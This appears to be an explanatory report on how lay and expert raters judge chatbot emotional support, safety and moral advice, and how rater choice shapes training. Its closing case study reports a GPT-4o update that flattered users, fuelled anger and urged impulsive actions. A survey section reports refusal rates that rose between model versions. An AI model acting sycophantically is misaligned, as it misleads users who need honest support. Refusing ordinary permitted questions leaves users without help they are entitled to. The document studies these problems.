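These shifts are fairly small. The "friend" stated uncertain motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often than the "therapist" did, and agreed about blame 7 points more often. It was no more likely to escalate the emotion, so its tone gave little sign of these differences. Across all the replies, the correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04. A developer can therefore ask for warmth without also getting agreement, but a warm tone won't help a rater guess whether a reply endorses the user's story.

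### How far the raters agreed

Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. For the lay comparison, 94 US adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies, and about three people rated each reply.

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two counselling raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
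| Pairs of lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and counselling average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and counselling average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and counselling average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Most of these figures are weighted kappas (agreement beyond chance), with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. For pairs of lay raters, Chi and colleagues used an intraclass correlation instead:

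$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{V_{\text{replies}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{replies}}$ is the variation in scores from real differences between replies, $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being more generous than others, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation. A value of 0.08 means that only 8% of the variation in lay scores for endorsing came from differences between the replies. With squared penalties, the two statistics are usually close, so it is reasonable to compare the rows.

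Averaging over more people helps. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of an average over $n$ raters is

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A company would need to average about 11 lay raters' scores for soothing and 46 for endorsing to reach a reliability of 0.80, the counselling raters' level of agreement on soothing. NVIDIA used three to five people per comparison, which would give a reliability of 0.21 to 0.30 for endorsing. A very large crowd would make the average stable, but the average could still be wrong.

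Chi and colleagues also checked whether lay raters noticed endorsement. Both counselling raters had marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters saw it in 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

That 60% probably understates how well lay raters could judge endorsement, because they also recognised its absence 86% of the time. For soothing, they recognised its presence 86% of the time but its absence only 59% of the time. Adding the two rates for each quality and subtracting 100, the total expected from guessing, gives 45 points for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsing. Lay majorities could therefore tell endorsing from its absence about as well as they could soothing, but they needed more convincing before they said that a reply endorsed something. Clearer instructions might change that.

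The counselling raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64, and the average lay rating matched their average about as well as they matched each other. This doesn't mean lay raters are equal to the experts, because averaging cancels out individual quirks and so gives averages an advantage in such comparisons. But the case for expert raters is much stronger for soothing and reframing than for endorsing, the quality that Chi and colleagues worry about most.

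### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

Raters for a typical preference dataset aren't asked to look for endorsement. The closest measure of overall preference in this experiment is the lay raters' helpfulness score. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend scored 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version with no instructions 2.73. Neither these scores nor the scores for how desirable the replies were differed reliably. Training a chatbot on these ratings would do almost nothing to make it answer more like the therapist.

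The instructions changed endorsement only modestly, so on many posts the friend's and the therapist's replies probably didn't differ much in endorsement. The result may not mean that people don't mind endorsement or can't see it. A better test would compare the helpfulness scores of endorsing and non-endorsing replies, regardless of which instruction produced them. The lay raters were also reading about a stranger's troubles, and people may be more forgiving of a reply that takes their side when the quarrel is their own.

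### Warmth is easier to spot than dismissal

A different group of experts produced a similar ranking. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which someone described a personal problem and another person, not a chatbot, tried to support them. Three experts, crowd workers and AI judges answered 21 questions about the replies, taken from four existing or new measures of empathy. The experts, all co-authors of the paper, were two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and none took part as a therapist.

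The table gives weighted kappas for some of the questions. The AI judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the question asks about | Experts with one another | AI judge with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
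| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Crowd workers matched the experts very well on warmth, the only question on which they reached the experts' typical level of agreement. They were worst at recognising when a reply brushed someone's feelings aside. They gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may give a supporter credit for good intentions.

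In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it made the person's trouble sound like everybody's. Of four crowd workers, one said it validated emotions, one said it encouraged the person to say more, one said it showed understanding, and one said it was dismissive.

In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. But the 48% is higher than the error rate of a typical crowd worker, because the chance that at least one person misreads a conversation rises with the number of raters. Three crowd workers typically rated each conversation. If they judged independently, each would need only about a 20% chance of misreading a reply to produce that figure, and a majority vote would often correct the mistake.

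More effort or training may not close the gap entirely. Some of the crowd workers, including those who did well on warmth, had up to an hour of training. When they judged whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, their agreement with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts.

Lay people do better on an easier task. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants reliably recognised replies that met the experts' criteria as more expressive of empathy. Most people can probably choose the more empathetic of two clearly different replies, but scoring how dismissive a single reply is seems to be much harder.

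### AI judges in place of experts

On the median question, the AI judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Chi and colleagues' newer AI judges also agreed well with the counselling average, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.72. So for many aspects of emotional support, a developer could have software apply an expert rubric to millions of replies, far more than a panel of clinicians could rate.

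The median hides a serious weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of dismissal, where it scored only 0.17, barely better than the crowd. That question would matter more than most to a developer worried about brisk replies to grieving people. Chi and colleagues' rubric has no matching item, so their results don't show whether newer judges have improved at it. Their two AI judges also agreed with each other on endorsing (0.75) more than either did with the counselling raters, so the models may share some blind spots.

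### Psychiatrists who agree on almost nothing

The experts so far mostly described what a reply does. They agree much less when asked whether a reply is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. The psychiatrists used a shared five-point rubric and had practised with it together for 90 minutes, but their intraclass correlations still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Their correlation on empathy was 0.20, lower than the 0.27 for Chi and colleagues' lay raters on soothing. They disagreed more about replies on suicide, where mistakes could do more harm, than about replies on ADHD.

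The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. When rating how well each reply handled the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply made no claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the more lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

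In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One first asks whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worries that a safe reply may be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. A third looks for cultural context and doubts that a single reply can suit everybody. Hiring more psychiatrists would give a better estimate of how common each view is, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement. In Coyne's terms, some apparent evidence about good support is a choice between defensible policies.

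The difference in agreement between the counselling raters and the psychiatrists may come partly from how the studies were designed. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with both high and low endorsement. Replies from leading chatbots may be much alike, and an intraclass correlation falls when the replies being rated are similar. Chi and colleagues' two raters also came from the same programme, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different approaches.

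Smaller studies show similar splits. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), two experts in clinical psychology chose opposite replies to the same client. One wanted the counsellor to go gradually and not offer an answer too early, while the other worried about blurring the boundary between client and therapist. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read conversations with simulated users and picked the risk level the designers had intended in 71.6% of 208 ratings. About 90% of the other ratings were lower than intended, though the simulated users may not have conveyed how much danger they were in.

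### Why experts are hard to copy

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of expert disagreement in a very different setting. Nine experts in language technology and IT had scored business proposals, and the researchers tried to get a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each expert's exact scores. With no examples to learn from, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time.

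The model could copy some judgments much better than others. A version edited to imitate the experts averaged 36% across them on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness. A reader can mostly judge technical validity from the proposal, while innovativeness takes outside knowledge and a sense of what matters. Similarly, in emotional support, Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed most on things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less on whether a supporter had shown understanding.

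Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding these to the information used to edit the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suspect that much expert judgment is tacit, and that people partly invent their reasons afterwards. This is awkward for companies that pay professionals to turn their judgment into rubrics. It may be less of a problem for rubrics about visible behaviour, since Chi and colleagues' AI judges applied theirs well. A stronger model might also make better use of the experts' criteria.

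The experts didn't always agree with themselves, either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest moved by just one point. (The percentages reported are all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small.)

### Liking a reply and feeling better

Experts' ratings are worth paying for if they track what helps people, which is a separate question from whether the experts agree. Very few experiments measure both how people receive a supportive message and how they feel afterwards. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) measured both in 115 people, mostly students, who spent 15 minutes writing about something stressful in their lives. Some wrote about their deepest emotions, and others about the consequences of the event and how they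 were coping with it.

Most participants then saw a short message, supposedly from another participant. In the comforting version, the writer said they had been through something similar and understood how it must have felt. In the reframing version, the writer admired how the participant had dealt with the situation and said that learning from such experiences was important. A control group saw no message.

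Recipients rated the two messages almost equally, at 3.21 and 3.17 out of 5. But among people who had written about their emotions, the effects were quite different:

| Message | Negative emotions afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Reframing | 1.64 |
| Comforting | 2.35 |
| None | 2.19 |

The comforting message did no better than silence. Ratings of the messages were unrelated to how people felt, with a correlation of 0.09, so a reward model trained on these ratings would not have learned which messages helped.

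Training a chatbot on this result alone would be rash. Each group had only about 20 people, and the study used only one message of each kind. The comforting message was generic enough to answer any story. Batenburg and Das measured emotions within minutes, so the benefit may not have lasted. They had also expected the opposite result for people who wrote about their emotions, and the statistical evidence weakened once they allowed for how serious each person's topic was. Neither message made any difference to people who had written about coping.

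Research on therapy gives more support to users' judgment. *Empathy* (2011), a meta-analysis covering 3,599 clients, found that therapy went better when the therapist seemed more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.31. Clients' and observers' impressions of the therapist's empathy predicted results better than the therapist's own. An update, *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, put the overall correlation at 0.28 across 6,138 clients, or about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Improvement may explain some of the correlation, since people who are getting better probably think more warmly of their therapist. A therapist rating their own empathy is also in a different position from a clinician rating a chatbot's. Still, the finding is a reason to consider how a reply felt to the person who received it.

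One result from Kumar and colleagues fits poorly with the rest of their study. For some conversations, they had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six aspects of empathy, the crowd agreed with these people more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers warn that the crowd's scores may resemble the support seekers' simply because both groups rated generously. If not, the crowd was better than the experts at predicting how a reply would feel, even though it was worse at applying the experts' standard.

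But an outside rater can't see everything that affects how a reply feels. In an experiment reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people found an AI partner more empathetic if they had chosen to talk to an AI than if they had wanted a human. An AI judge found no difference in empathy between the replies the two groups received.

A chatbot can also help people while pleasing them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot designed to reframe people's beliefs reduced their distress for a sustained period. Users also rated the chatbot well above the control group's survey app for empathy and support. A survey app is a weak comparison, but the result suggests that a chatbot can question someone's account of events without seeming cold.

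### Which experts, and whose standard

This evidence supports hiring raters who know about emotional support, but it doesn't support hiring physicists or bankers for the job. A physicist who judges a reply to a bereaved user is a lay rater, and the simplest guess is that they would do about as well as the adults Chi and colleagues recruited online. If so, replacing generalist raters with physicists would make little difference to how well emotional support is judged, though better pay might lead to more careful reading. The clinicians whom some companies now consult do have the relevant training.

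The experiments also assume that the experts' standard is right, but users may disagree. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that the roles people give chatbots may conflict with clinical recommendations. Users also want different things. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), many participants valued having their feelings confirmed, but one wrote that it "might have been better if it had challenged me". *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports that negative feelings fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale after an AI helped people see their situation differently, but some participants in great distress wanted more direct comfort.

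A clinician may know what tends to help people over the following month, but the user knows whether they want that kind of help tonight or just want somebody to listen. Someone complaining about a friend could reasonably find the reply "she may be struggling" irritating, even if it scores well for reframing.

Often a chatbot can satisfy both. The two invented replies share an opening that acknowledges the hurt, supports the user as a person and doesn't speculate about the friend's motives. A chatbot could stop there and offer another explanation only if the user seemed to want one. Because soothing and endorsing are nearly unrelated, a developer could reward this kind of reply without making the chatbot colder.

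Neutrality won't work for everyone. Someone whose partner has hit them may need to hear plainly that it was wrong, and a carefully neutral reply could sound like doubt. A chatbot trained never to endorse a user's view would fail that person, so somebody still has to judge when a user deserves agreement.

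## Surveys of raters: offence, refusals and everyday right and wrong

Specialist raters may differ from other people in age, income, politics or sense of what is rude, as well as in training. A chatbot trained on their choices could reflect those differences. How much its behaviour would change depends partly on who did the rating before them.

### The first raters already had degrees

Two papers from 2022 best describe the people who rated early chatbots. Chalkidis (2025) collected the raters' details in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies had published about six families of models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Just over half were in Southeast Asia and 17% were in the US. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's education. Anthropic hired mainly through Amazon's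 Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic's raters all lived in the US, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had an undergraduate or master's education.

The early generalist raters were already much better educated than the public, so graduates have been influencing chatbots' manners for a few years. Replacing people like them with specialists changes what the raters studied, and probably their age and pay, more than whether they went to university.

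Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, note that only 28 people supplied most of the comparisons in Anthropic's published dataset. The dataset has about 160,000 comparisons, so those 28 made at least 2,800 each on average.

Companies have since stopped giving this kind of detail. Chalkidis found nothing about the raters' backgrounds in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 describe data workers' tasks, but not who the workers are. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but didn't say whether those include preference data. Secrecy may be one reason. Chalkidis also points to the companies' growing interest in reasoning and tool use, and to their use of training data written by models. Without these details, outsiders can't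 compare the old raters with the new ones, and have to rely on researchers who recorded their own raters' backgrounds.

### Education, age and the politeness of an email

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 506 people rate the politeness of 3,718 work emails and another 262 rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The samples matched the US population by sex, age and race. The table gives the average difference between groups after adjusting for the other characteristics and for which text each person saw. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.

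| Raters | Compared with | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | High school | −0.145 | −0.015* |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.135 | +0.052* |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.305 | −0.141 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.249 | +0.309 |
| Women | Men | −0.042 | −0.022* |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 | +0.184 |
| Hispanic | Asian | +0.057* | −0.405 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 | −0.104 |

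People with degrees found the same emails slightly less polite. The gap was less than a fifth of the difference between the original emails, which averaged 2.8, and versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite, which averaged 3.6. A graduate degree made no difference beyond a college degree. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of people labelling sexist tweets, likewise reports no significant difference between raters with bachelor's and master's degrees. If a company replaces a generalist who has a history degree with someone who has a master's in chemistry, these results give little reason to expect the new rater to judge manners differently.

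Age made more difference than education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which reanalyses samples of the same ratings, also finds the clearest gaps between age groups. A company that asks for ten years' experience in banking will end up with older raters, and their age could affect the ratings more than their banking experience does.

Even these gaps may not affect a chatbot trained on comparisons. Suppose someone who left education after high school would score two emails 3.4 and 3.0 for politeness, and a graduate would score both 0.14 lower. They would still choose the same email as the politer one. A rater who is stricter about everything by the same amount therefore doesn't change what the reward model learns. Graduates would change the training only if they ranked the emails differently, and an average shift in ratings doesn't show whether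 they do.

A shift matters more when raters must answer yes or no. In the study of sexist tweets, the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater, while the odds for a Latino rater were 0.46 times as high. If a White rater has a 30% chance of calling a tweet sexist, those ratios imply about 70% for a Black rater and 16% for a Latino one. These differences are large and in the same direction as Pei and Jurgens' results for offensive comments, though the content of the tweets still mattered more than who was reading them.

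The closest work to ordinary chatbot use is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), in which 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated chatbot replies. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, although Pei and Jurgens had found no clear difference between men and women over offensive comments. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated the replies 27.9% higher than liberals, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants. When the researchers trained models on the ratings of different social groups, the models behaved differently, so raters' backgrounds can affect the finished chatbot, at least when a company trains it on one group alone. But those groups differed in gender, politics and race, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of a professional credential.

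### Individuals differ more than groups

A rater's background is a poor predictor of their judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating, sometimes with the rater's age, gender, race and education as input, and sometimes with only an identification number.

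For raters whose other judgments were in the training data, the background details improved the predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made almost no further difference. For raters who were not in the training data, the details did not help. They had mainly helped with people who had an unusual combination of characteristics, such as the only rater of a certain age, race and education, because the combination identified them individually.

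This doesn't contradict the politeness results. With 25,000 ratings, researchers can detect an average gap of 0.14 points even if it is useless for guessing what one person will say. Which of the two matters to a company depends on how many raters it has. Suppose personal strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two panels of 28 people from the same population would then typically differ by about

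$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{28}} \approx 0.13$$

which is almost the size of the education gap. With 1,000 people on each panel, the chance difference falls to about 0.02, and a gap of 0.14 between graduates and others would stand out. For a dataset that depends on 28 people, it may matter more which 28 they are than what their diplomas say. For a very large workforce, individual quirks mostly cancel out, and any shared tilt remains.

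### Specialists and crowd workers on the same answers

In the MultiPref dataset, specialists and generalists rated the same chatbot replies. Four people judged each of its 10,461 pairs of replies. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes two of the four as ordinary crowd workers and two as experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

*Diverging Preferences* reports that raters preferred different replies on 39% of pairs, even after setting aside cases in which nobody felt strongly. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. When two experts disagree that often, a disagreement between an expert and a crowd worker over one pair is weak evidence that the difference in their credentials caused it.

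*Whose Gold?* also compares how the two groups would rank the six models that wrote the replies. The rankings were the same when they were based only on pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers agreed with each other. That is reassuring for picking the best model, but less so for training, because a reward model learns from every comparison, and two groups can agree on which model is better overall while disagreeing about hundreds of its replies.

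MultiPref's experts judged replies on subjects they knew, so the study can't show how a chemist would compare two replies to "I'm done with her". None of the other studies here had specialists and generalists rate the same personal messages. Any estimate of how credentials affect a rater's sense of manners or morals is therefore inferred from research on education and occupation.

### Unsafe answers

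Safety ratings offer another comparison between experts and ordinary people, and here the experts specialised in what they were judging. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. After removing careless raters, they had ratings of every conversation from each of 104 people in the US. One of Google's trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label.

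The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. A company that switched from a crowd to experts like these would therefore label about 91 more of the conversations unsafe.

The experts weren't necessarily better at recognising harm, because the definition of "unsafe" included breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand or raising a polarising topic. They write the guidelines for Google's raters, and someone who wrote the policy should notice more breaches of it. In Coyne's terms, they may have been extending the company's judgment rather than supplying better evidence about danger.

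Majority voting probably explains some of the gap too. A third of all the individual crowd ratings were "unsafe", but if 45% of people call a conversation unsafe, the crowd's verdict is still "safe". Smaller panels make the outcome partly a matter of luck. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will do so about 35% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 \approx 0.35$$

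The same reply could thus enter the training data as safe or unsafe depending on who was working that afternoon.

### Unwelcome refusals

A rater can call a reply unsafe without wanting the chatbot to refuse. For example, someone can find a joke offensive and still think people should be able to ask for it. The best source here on how people react to refusals is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They were supposed to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial.

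Refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" lowered a reply's score, and disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by less. Refusals, disclaimers and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The analysis pooled all participants, so we can't tell whether graduates or older people minded refusals more than others did. The models date from around 2023, and people may react differently to a current chatbot that explains why it won't help.

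These participants were scoring answers to their own questions. People are usually annoyed when a chatbot doesn't answer their question, even in the rare case where refusing was right. When Anthropic's 2022 raters worked on harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies, which Anthropic trained the model to avoid. The same person could therefore teach a chatbot to answer or to refuse, depending on the set-up.

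Instructions can have a similar effect. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. A conscientious rater might prefer a direct answer to a borderline question under the first instruction and a refusal under the second. When raters judge refusals, their instructions may matter more than whether they have a degree in physics.

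Refusal rates can also change quickly between versions. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey, a large survey of values and opinions, to ten commercial models, 20 times each. Mistral Large refused 0.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time, up from 8.5% for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. That increase looks more like a company's decision about opinion questions than a change in who was rating, although the researchers didn't investigate the cause.

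### Everyday right and wrong

Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad because their parents are getting old. One reply might stress what the user wants from life, another a child's duty to their parents, and another the security of a steady salary. All three could be kind, accurate and well written. Zhang and colleagues studied choices between replies roughly like these with 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their samples matched each country's population by education as well as age, gender and region.

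Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, with four replies to choose from for each. One reply was a Llama model's usual answer. The researchers prepared the other three: two that took opposite sides on a question of values and one that was balanced. Most prompts concerned two contrasts political scientists use to compare societies, secular against traditional values and self-expression against economic and physical security. For example, a reply to someone struggling with a loss could offer the comfort of faith or observe that healing takes time.

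People's choices varied widely within each country, while the average differences between countries were small. The 21 models tested were much more alike than the people were. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Better raters could not have fixed this alone, because they can only choose from the replies they are shown. If every reply to a bereaved user is secular, for example, priests and physicists will produce much the same data about faith. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Training on the usual sets barely moved a chatbot towards any particular value, but training on the varied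 sets made it beat its original version about 70% to 90% of the time, according to an AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues later published Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons between varied replies. It has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country. The influence of education is therefore hard to rule out, even in a project designed to capture a wide range of values.

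Today's models are already closer to the values of more educated people. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 survey respondents in 30 countries, scoring each pairing of model and respondent from 0 to 1 by how close their answers were. People with more education, more money and white-collar jobs scored higher, and those with doctorates scored noticeably higher than those with master's degrees. The gaps were small: people who found it easiest to live on their income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest, or about 0.2 points per question on a five-point scale. The researchers can't tell whether this pattern comes from raters or from the text that models learn from. If it comes partly from raters, hiring more people with doctorates is unlikely to correct it.

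Country mattered more in this survey than in Zhang and colleagues' work. Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, a wider gap than any between social groups. The two results can be reconciled because many of the survey questions concern public issues influenced by national politics and media. On a subset about personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. All of the recorded characteristics together, including country and background, explained only 28% to 43% of the variation between people, depending on the model.

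None of this research establishes which moral advice is correct. Zhang and colleagues count a model as matching people if it gives the kind of reply people choose, and Wightman and colleagues count it as closer to people if it gives the answers they give. A forum's majority verdict on a quarrel between flatmates wouldn't establish it either, since a majority that has heard one side can be wrong. Researchers' own raters may also be unusual people. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 people compared human-written and AI-written ways out of moral dilemmas. All had at least an undergraduate degree, and 36 were British or American.

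When nothing settles the right answer, it matters how well one group's choice suits everyone else. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* tests this with a simulation that repeatedly lets a small group pick its favourite of the 21 models, then checks how much the wider population liked that model. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 White Americans chose, the population as a whole did slightly better than with a representative group, but people who weren't White did worse, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it beside other models.

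Nobody has run that simulation with a panel of accountants, but the earlier formula for the end point of training suggests that they could make a difference when raters are almost evenly split. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is on a dating app, and 52% of generalists but only 48% of specialists prefer the reply that says yes. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either reply, the chatbot would say yes about 69% of the time if trained on the generalists' choices and about 31% if trained on the specialists'. If the figures were 80% and 76% instead, both chatbots would say yes more than 99.99% of the time.

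A small difference between groups of raters would therefore hardly matter on questions where most people agree, but it could reverse the usual advice where opinion is almost evenly split. A company that kept the percentages for each answer could find the closely divided questions before training and have the chatbot explain the case for each answer instead of picking one.

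## Case reports: assistants whose manner got worse

Surveys and rating experiments can only suggest how changing the raters would affect a chatbot. Companies have released chatbots whose manner got worse from one version to the next, which engineers call a regression. In a few cases, they have published enough for outsiders to look for the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It might well have praised a user who wrote "I'm done with her" about a friend. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each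 conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

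Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a measured reply starts with a reward 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. If $d$ is the remaining lead and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the ideal end point of training gives the flattering reply a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{d/\beta}}$$

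where $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the flattering share is about 5% with none of the changes, 14% with one, 35% with two and 65% with all three. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see a modest rise in flattery, and only if they were measuring flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new version. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) puts the number of signals OpenAI checked in the hundreds. The results were generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems,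 such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it in a trial whether or not its replies have improved, so the clicks were not an independent check on the training.

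Overall preference rates can also hide a problem in personal conversation. Lambert wonders whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Suppose users preferred the new version in 55% of comparisons on ordinary tasks, but in only 20% of comparisons about emotional matters. If emotional matters make up 2% of the traffic, the overall preference is still 54.3%, and the new version looks like a clear improvement. In the real trial, many people with emotional problems may have liked the flattery too.

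### Testers who thought the model felt wrong

At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to each new version before its release, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They specialise in how chatbots should behave rather than in a subject such as chemistry or law. They know the Model Spec thoroughly and have long experience of judging whether replies follow it.

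Even the testers did not clearly identify the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company therefore had to weigh their vague unease against favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

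The specialists were right to have doubts here, despite ordinary users' approval. This fits the finding by Chi and colleagues that lay raters often fail to notice when a reply endorses a one-sided story. It also counts against the idea that companies could fix chatbots' manners just by listening to more ordinary people.

However, a user who clicks thumbs-up, unlike a paid generalist rater, is judging a reply to their own message and may enjoy being told they are right. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, especially if that person is the user. A generalist who reads a stranger's complaint about a friend has less reason to want the chatbot to take the stranger's side. The users who click may also be unusual. Lambert has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, since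 frustration more easily explains thumbs-down.

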